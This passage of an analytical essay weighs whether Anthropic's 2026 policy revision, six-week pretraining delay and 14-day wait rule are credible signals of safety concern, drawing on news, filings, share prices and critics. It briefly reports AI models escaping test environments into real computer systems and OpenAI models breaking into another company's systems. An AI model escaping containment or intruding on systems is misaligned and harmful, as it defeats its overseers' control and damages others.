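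The remaining two explanations are hard to separate. An impossible security requirement does little harm while nobody expects it to apply, so fixing bad drafting becomes urgent as the threshold gets closer. Karnofsky's complaints were mostly about the higher thresholds, which leaders thought their models might reach within two years. An outsider can therefore accept that the promise was badly written and still treat the revision as evidence that Anthropic expected to reach those thresholds soon.

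Karnofsky's account is itself cheap talk, but the parts that helped his critics are more believable, such as his admission that the last chance to change the promise might come fairly soon. Anthropic's internal forecasts from 2025 would be better evidence, especially any that staff wrote before the company began discussing a revision.

The revision also removed a possible source of evidence about Anthropic. Mowshowitz argues in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that, for outsiders, the main purpose of the old safety levels was to make Anthropic keep its commitments even when this was expensive, or at least admit that it hadn't. Outsiders would have learned a lot about the company from either outcome.

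### The delay of November 2026

On 30 November 2026, eleven days after Anthropic's shares began trading, Amodei announced that the company had delayed pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first and usually the longest stage of training. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that Anthropic wanted the time to improve security and alignment, and would extend the delay if it was not satisfied by January. Amodei said no specific incident had prompted the decision and that its purpose was "to hold ourselves to a higher standard of safety."

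Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that Anthropic had also already moved dozens of technical staff from model-building teams to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and was moving more than 100 others, including several senior leaders. According to Scripps News, the company was also setting up new computing systems to protect its model weights.

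Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models. Tech Trenches describes this as a hold on some newer models until the company's filters against misuse improve. Existing products stayed on sale, and Anthropic had released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November.

Anthropic adopted a rule that it will wait 14 days after it finishes training a model that advances the frontier before using that model for research meant to make future models more capable. Alignment, security and other safety research is exempt. Amodei called the rule an experiment, and The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving* (2026) reports that the wait could become longer over time.

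### What a delay without an incident shows

OpenAI paused work in July after its models had broken into another company's systems. Even a fairly careless company might have paused after that. A company that delays without such an incident seems to be making a voluntary sacrifice for the sake of caution, but it may know about a danger that outsiders don't, or it may have commercial reasons to delay.

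Anthropic could lose revenue by delaying a release. More than 80 percent of its revenue in a recent quarter came from models less than six months old, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*. A draft prospectus described a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of releases as necessary to stay competitive, according to The Indian Express's *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks*. Customers could keep using the current models during a six-week delay, so the company would not lose six weeks of that revenue, but it could lose some customers to a competitor with a newer model.

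The effect on dangerous capabilities is probably smaller. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, gives estimates from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In its model, the pretraining delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, partly because other research continues, though Lifland thinks this is a slight underestimate. Keeping the 14-day wait throughout a period of rapid acceleration would postpone full automation of AI research by about two weeks and automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four.

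The delay also protects Anthropic's property. On 26 October the company told investors that it had delayed pretraining a new base model for more than a month to guard against theft of its weights and intellectual property, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO*. This is probably the same delay, as Tech Trenches assumes. Better security would keep a model away from competitors as well as terrorists, so a company that cared only about profit might want it too. Moving senior staff from building models to alignment is harder to explain by profit alone.

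The same filing described four models that got out of their test environments and into real computer systems, in sessions lasting 10 to 34 hours. These failures gave the company a general reason for caution, though Amodei's statement that no specific incident prompted the delay can still be true.

### The rise in Anthropic's shares

Anthropic's shares closed 15.9 percent higher on the day of the announcement, at $106.45. If the announcement caused the rise, the owners gained from it, so a company with no interest in safety would also have had a reason to make the same announcement.

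But there were other reasons for the shares to rise. MSCI, a company that compiles stock indexes, was adding Anthropic to its global indexes at the end of that day, so funds that track them had to buy the shares. CFi.CN's *AI安全框架与MSCI纳入提振Anthropic股价* (2026), an unsigned report on a Chinese finance site, also mentions new "buy" ratings from brokers and bargain hunting after the price fell below $83. The shares had already gained roughly 11 percent the previous Friday, according to EconoTimes' *ANT Climbs as MSCI's Dec. 1 Anthropic Addition Approaches* (2026). The Nasdaq index rose 1.45 percent on the Monday.

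Scripps News put the company's value at around $1.3 trillion, so the rise in its shares added roughly $200 billion. If the announcement accounted for even a tenth of that, it was worth about $20 billion to shareholders, more than the $16.8 billion of third-quarter revenue that Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*.

A signal's cost, though, depends on what the company expected when it acted, not on what happened later. If the October filing describes the same delay, Anthropic chose it at least five weeks before the rise, while warning investors that pauses in training could delay revenue and leave it behind competitors. The rise therefore weakens the announcement as evidence of concern more than it weakens the delay. It also suggests that investors will tolerate a short delay, so the company would risk less by delaying again, and a second delay would reveal less about its motives.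 The public may still benefit, since a company needs less courage to be careful when it risks less.

The rise is also weak evidence against Karnofsky's prediction that a company pausing alone would look deluded and help its competitors raise money. He was thinking of a long pause in which a company might lose its position, and a six-week delay doesn't test that.

### How critics read the delay

Tech Trenches notes that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see when pretraining starts. It believes the company moved something, because a false prospectus would carry legal risk. But it also points out that Anthropic described the delay to investors as a risk and later to the public as safety leadership. Both descriptions can be accurate, since a delay can cost money and improve safety, but the company chose which to emphasize for each audience.

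Thompson (2026), in *Frontier Overhangs*, made a different objection in September, before Anthropic announced the delay. He accepted that calls to slow down might be sincere but thought a slower pace would also benefit the leading companies strategically. If so, a delay is weaker evidence of their concern for safety.

Mowshowitz had read the October filing to mean that Anthropic would not slow down on its own, except to admit outside evaluators. The 14-day wait is a small exception to that reading, so he and others who shared it should become slightly more optimistic about the company. From its wider record, he thinks Anthropic sometimes does the right thing even when it hurts the company in the near term and sometimes doesn't, and that circumstances sometimes force its decisions in ways that are not obvious.

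A larger sacrifice got less publicity. According to Tech Trenches, Amodei wrote in October that Anthropic had held back its Mythos model from February to June and had probably given up much of a several-month lead. A company that wanted only good publicity would probably have announced this sooner. The delay seems to be better evidence of concern than the six weeks, provided that Anthropic held the model back for safety and not because it wasn't ready to sell.

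### A small rule after a large one

Anthropic adopted the 14-day wait nine months after it dropped its promise to pause. The new commitment is much smaller, but it applies to every model that advances the frontier, while the old one would have stopped the company only if safeguards fell behind. If a new model doubles the pace of research, a 14-day wait delays its successor by seven days. A promise to pause for a year creates about the same expected delay if it has a 2 percent chance of taking effect (0.02 × 365 ≈ 7). A company that makes the small promise may therefore be giving up as much time as one that makes the large promise and doesn't expect to have to keep it.

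The small rule also avoids some of the "grey zone" problem. The wait begins without anyone having to conclude that a model is dangerous, so staff are under less pressure to interpret ambiguous test results favorably. They still have to decide whether a model advances the frontier and whether a project counts as safety work. For example, a project to make a model follow instructions more reliably could make it both safer and more useful for building the next one.

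Breaking the rule would gain Anthropic at most two weeks, so keeping it would show only that the company can resist a fairly small temptation, not what it would do if a promise required it to stop for a year. But each new frontier model gives outsiders another chance to see whether Anthropic keeps its word, if somebody can check. Tech Trenches notes that Amodei's essay doesn't say who will check the 14 days or record which jobs use the new model. Anthropic has let METR's researchers work inside the company once, so it could give outside evaluators those records and the date pretraining starts, and let them publish whether it kept the rule.
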